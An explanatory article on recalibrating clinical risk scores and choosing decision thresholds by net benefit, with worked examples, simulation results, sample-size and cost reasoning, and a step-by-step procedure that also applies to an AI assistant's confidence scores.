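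*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* recommends plotting net benefit against the cut-off in this way before recalibrating. The highest point on the plot is the greatest net benefit that any order-preserving recalibration could achieve. If the net benefit at the current cut-off is within one standard error of that maximum, there is little evidence that recalibration would help. The doctor with a 20% threshold is already at the highest point and can leave the score alone.

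Even then, the score's probabilities are a poor basis for planning. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) splits net benefit into the amount that the stated probabilities imply and a correction for miscalibration among the selected patients. The 350 patients selected at the 20% threshold have an average stated probability of 54%, which implies a net benefit of 0.149, but the clinic gets only 0.084. Recalibrating can't recover the difference, because the stated probabilities overestimated the benefit.

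Recalibration is the better remedy when people with different thresholds use the same score, because each would otherwise need a separate cut-off. It is also better when people read the score itself. If the clinic only moves the cut-off, the right patients get a biopsy, but the clinic still tells some of them that their risk is 90% when it is 70%.

The methods can also give different results when accuracy falls as confidence rises over part of the calibration curve. Suppose an assistant gives equal numbers of answers at 70%, 80% and 95% confidence, and they are right 72%, 90% and 76% of the time, perhaps because it is most confident about popular misconceptions. A user with a threshold of 85% should accept only the middle group, but no single cut-off can select it. Isotonic regression also fails, because it merges the top two groups at 83% and the user then rejects both. Replacing each group's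 confidence with its own success rate would work, but it reorders the cases, and *Recalibration Methods* regards any change that does so as a new model. In a small sample, the dip in the curve may also be due to chance.

### Recalibration aimed at the threshold

Since a logistic correction can't fit the whole curve, statisticians have tried to make it fit near the decision threshold. *Recalibration Methods* offers two versions. The weighted version gives more weight to patients whose observed event rate is near the threshold. The constrained version uses the best-fitting intercept and slope among those that bring the estimated net benefit within one standard error of the highest achievable value.

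The researchers tested both corrections on simulated patients, using a threshold of 30%. They fitted each correction to between 500 and 10,000 cases and evaluated it on a million others. The table shows net benefit as a percentage of its maximum, which equals the event rate.

| Error in the score | Cases used | Uncorrected | Logistic | Weighted | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low near the threshold, too high elsewhere | 500 | 43.0 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 45.8 |
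| Too low near the threshold, too high elsewhere | 5,000 | 43.0 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| Too high everywhere | 500 | 28.2 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 41.7 |
| Too high everywhere | 5,000 | 28.2 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 43.5 |

When the score was too high everywhere, ordinary logistic recalibration achieved nearly all of the gain. Focusing recalibration on the threshold helped most when scores near it were off in the opposite direction from scores elsewhere, and then mainly when there were thousands of cases.

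Russell (2020), in *Targeted Recalibration Using Single-knot Splines to Improve the Clinical Utility*, got better results from small samples by letting the correction bend once. The correction consists of two straight lines on the log-odds scale, which meet at the score where the observed frequency equals the threshold. If the threshold is 30% and patients with a score of 12% have the event 30% of the time, the bend goes at 12%. With 500 cases and the first kind of error in the table, this method reached 50.9% of the maximum, compared with 45.0% for logistic recalibration. Putting the bend at the median score reached 47.3%, so over a third of the improvement came from having any bend. In two of Russell's eight settings, a bend at the score where the frequency equals the overall event rate did slightly better than one aimed at the threshold. The simulated errors also had sharp bends, which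 favours methods that can bend.

Results on real data are less encouraging. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, fitted a logistic correction only to cases near the threshold and tested it on 59 combinations of dataset and threshold. For logistic regression models, average net benefit rose from 56.7% to 56.9% of its maximum. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, it fell from 67.5% to 63.0%, probably because the researchers fitted the correction to predictions for the same cases that had trained the model. A flexible model predicts those cases better than new ones, so the correction did not suit new cases. The uncorrected XGBoost models still beat every version of logistic regression by about ten points, so using a better model helped far more than correcting predictions near the threshold.

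*Recalibration Methods* also includes a real example, an American cardiovascular risk calculator that doctors use to prescribe statins when predicted risk reaches 7.5%. Among all 4,830 eligible people in a large cohort, ordinary logistic recalibration came close to the best achievable net benefit. The 538 Black men had an average predicted risk of 12.5% but an event rate of 7.1%, and for them the constrained and weighted methods looked better. Before correction for overfitting, net benefit was 17.9% of its maximum with logistic recalibration, 27.4% with the constrained method and 30.4% with the weighted one.

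Converting these corrections into cut-offs shows that the comparison is fragile. Prescribing at a recalibrated 7.5% is the same as prescribing at an original score of 13.3% under logistic recalibration and 13.1% under the constrained version. Moving the cut-off by 0.2 percentage points can hardly raise the true net benefit by half. Only about 38 of these men had an event, so a few who happened to score between 13.1% and 13.3% could account for the difference. The researchers warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

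### When only a bound on the error is known

A hospital adopting a new score may have no local outcomes to draw a calibration curve from, but it may still be willing to assume that no stated probability is off by more than some amount, α. Rothblum and Yona propose choosing the cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret. A cut-off's worst-case regret is the most its loss could exceed that of the best cut-off in hindsight, given errors of up to α.

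For thresholds between α and 1 − α, the answer is to use t itself. Closer to the ends of the scale, the best cut-off is:

- 2t − α, when t is between α/2 and α
- 2t − (1 − α), when t is between 1 − α and 1 − α/2

Below α/2 the rule is to act on everyone, and above 1 − α/2 to act on no one.

Suppose t is 8% and α is ten percentage points. The cut-off is then 2 × 8% − 10% = 6%. A patient with a stated risk of 6% could have a true risk anywhere from 0% to 16%, since risks can't be negative. If the doctor treats, the worst case is a true risk of 0%, where the loss is proportional to 8 − 0 = 8. If the doctor withholds treatment, the worst case is a true risk of 16%, where the loss is proportional to 16 − 8 = 8. These worst-case losses are equal at a stated risk of 6%, and above that the loss from withholding treatment is larger. With a threshold of 30%, the true risk could be ten points above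 or below the stated risk, so there is no reason to move the cut-off.

By the same reasoning, a cautious user of an AI assistant should be even more cautious. Someone who needs a 93% chance that an answer is right, and thinks the assistant's stated confidence could be off by ten points, should accept only answers with a stated confidence above 2 × 93% − 90% = 96%.

Rothblum and Yona derive a second rule for when the hospital can bound only the ECE. This rule moves the cut-off further than the first, because the average error can be small even when the error in one group is large. With an ECE of up to 0.10 and a threshold of 8%, it puts the cut-off at the bottom of the scale, so the doctor treats almost everyone.

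They tried both rules on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. When the model was well calibrated, the ECE rule gave a small gain on average, and the rule based on the largest error often did harm. Among patients who had been short of oxygen, the model was poorly calibrated and at some thresholds was worse than a default strategy. With α set at 0.2, the ECE rule almost eliminated that harm. But an α that large lost a lot of net benefit when the model had plenty of training data, so the bound needs to be realistic.

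For decisions with more than two possible outcomes, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) find in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that trusting the forecasts without adjustment is the best worst-case policy if they meet a condition called decision calibration. This condition is much weaker than full calibration.

### How much evidence a correction needs

A small validation sample can make a well-calibrated score look miscalibrated. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. At a predicted risk of 90%, the studies' calibration curves gave observed risks from about 60% to 100%. A hospital that recalibrated the model with the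 lowest curve would have replaced a correct 90% with about 60%.

The usual advice of 200 events and 200 non-events is only a starting point. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* reports that, for the same covid-19 model, estimating the calibration slope reasonably precisely requires 949 patients and 408 events. The observed-to-expected ratio requires only 182 events, so it is an easier first check.

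These totals cover the whole scale, but a decision depends on the cases near the threshold. Of the 150 invented patients with a stated probability of 0.30, 22% have cancer. If that were an ordinary sample, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 29%, so a doctor with a threshold of 25% couldn't tell whether these patients should have a biopsy. Narrowing the interval to three points either way would take about 730 patients with that score, 160 of them with cancer. Errors are hardest to detect where the frequency is close to the threshold, but those errors also do the least harm per patient.

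With little data, the safest correction is to adjust only the intercept, which shifts all the predicted risks up or down and requires estimating a single number. *Recalibration Methods* advises against recalibrating automatically, because the cause of the miscalibration might be a measurement problem that the hospital can fix directly. The paper also assumes that the outcomes come from people who did not receive the treatment, since effective treatment makes correct predictions look too high.

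The correction needs testing on cases that weren't used to fit it. *Cite What You Explore* (2026), which evaluates a medical language-model system, fitted a correction to one set of records and applied it unchanged to another before calculating net benefit. All three models it compared did better than sending every patient for review. But the paper reports decision curves only for the corrected probabilities, so it doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

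Even a good correction goes out of date. Riley and colleagues want the covid-19 model validated again because vaccines arrived after it was developed. An AI assistant can change faster, since a new model version or a reworded instruction may immediately alter how often answers given 90% confidence are correct. A moved cut-off goes out of date just as easily, and the change is harder to notice because nobody expects the raw score to match the observed frequencies.

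### The dispute over confidence intervals

Statisticians disagree about whether a gain in net benefit needs a confidence interval. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* proposed in 2008 that researchers choose a few key thresholds, resample the data at least 1,000 times, and report an interval for the difference between two strategies at each threshold. Riley and colleagues recommend samples large enough to estimate net benefit precisely. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) doubt that conventional precision is relevant for net benefit.

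Decision theory gives a reason not to wait for statistical significance. A clinic with a threshold of 20% must either biopsy the 150 patients at 0.30 or not. Biopsying them raises net benefit by 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.016 if the 1,000 cases are a random sample. A gain of that size would need a sample of about 11,000 to be statistically significant. A clinic that waits for a sample that large is choosing not to biopsy these patients in the meantime, and that option has the lower expected value.

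That argument is sound for the choice itself, but the uncertainty still matters for deciding whether to collect more data. If we treat the estimate as roughly normal, there is a 28% chance that biopsying these patients is the wrong policy. Learning the truth would raise expected net benefit by about 0.001, equivalent to one cancer found per 1,000 patients. A single clinic might reasonably skip the study, but a national screening programme with a million patients would gain the equivalent of 1,000 cancers found and should pay for it.

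A precise estimate of net benefit can also fail to show whether using a model is better than treating everyone. For the covid-19 model at a threshold of 10%, *Extended sample size calculations* gives a required sample of 38 patients. The model's expected net benefit is 0.371, compared with about 0.367 for treating everyone. The target precision allows an interval about 0.09 wide, more than 20 times this difference. Comparing the two options requires an interval for the difference itself, as the 2008 paper recommended.

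### Whether the gain repays its cost

Baker, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2012), in *Evaluating a New Marker for Risk Prediction Using the Test Tradeoff*, show how to compare a gain with the effort of obtaining it. The test tradeoff is the smallest number of tests per extra true positive at which a new marker is still worth adding. It equals 1 divided by the gain in net benefit and applies to recalibrated predictions as well as blood tests.

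Perfect recalibration of the invented score raises net benefit by 0.006 at a threshold of 25%, a tradeoff of 167 predictions per true positive. At 50%, the gain is 0.024 and the tradeoff is 42. The "true positive" here is a unit of value, not an extra cancer found. At 25%, recalibration finds 33 fewer cancers per 1,000 patients but avoids 117 needless biopsies. Avoiding three needless biopsies counts as much as finding one cancer, so the avoided biopsies are worth 39 cancers found, and the net gain is 6 per 1,000 patients.

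Suppose it costs $20,000 to follow up outcomes and fit the correction, and the hospital expects to use the correction for 5,000 patients before it goes out of date. At a threshold of 25%, the benefit is equivalent to finding 30 cancers, at about $670 each, which most hospitals would consider cheap. At a threshold of 20%, the correction would have no benefit.

A firm can often do this calculation in dollars. In the earlier example with a threshold of 85%, accepting answers that are right only 80% of the time loses $5 per answer compared with sending them to a reviewer. With 2,000 such answers a month, the firm loses $10,000 a month. Thoroughly checking a random 400 of them, at $20 each, would cost $8,000 and measure their accuracy to within about four points, which is enough to tell 80% from 85%.

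### A procedure for a hospital or a firm

1. Write down the decision and its threshold, or the range of thresholds among users, before looking at any results. For an AI's answers, work out the reviewer's accuracy and the price of a review first.
2. Collect recent cases from the place where the score will be used, including cases on both sides of the cut-off. A firm should check a random sample of the answers that users would normally accept. Set some cases aside for testing.
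3. Compare the event rate among the selected cases with the threshold. If it is lower, stop acting on the score at the current cut-off. If the event rate among the remaining cases is above the threshold, acting on everyone would be better than using the score.
4. Plot net benefit against the cut-off. If the current cut-off is close to the best one, leave the score alone for this decision.
5. Otherwise, look for a cause, such as a changed unit of measurement, a missing field or a different mix of cases, and fix it if possible.
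6. If a program applies one threshold and nobody reads the number, move the cut-off. If several people use the score or read it, recalibrate. As a rough guide, adjust only the intercept with a few dozen events, use logistic recalibration with a few hundred, and try isotonic regression or a method aimed at the threshold with thousands of cases. If there are no outcomes yet, use Rothblum and Yona's cut-off with a realistic bound.
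7. On the cases set aside, compare the corrected score with the original and with both default strategies. Choose the one with the highest net benefit after subtracting costs, and collect more data if a mistake would affect many people.
8. Check the observed-to-expected ratio on a fixed schedule, and go back to step 2 when it drifts or when the model, its instructions or the population changes.
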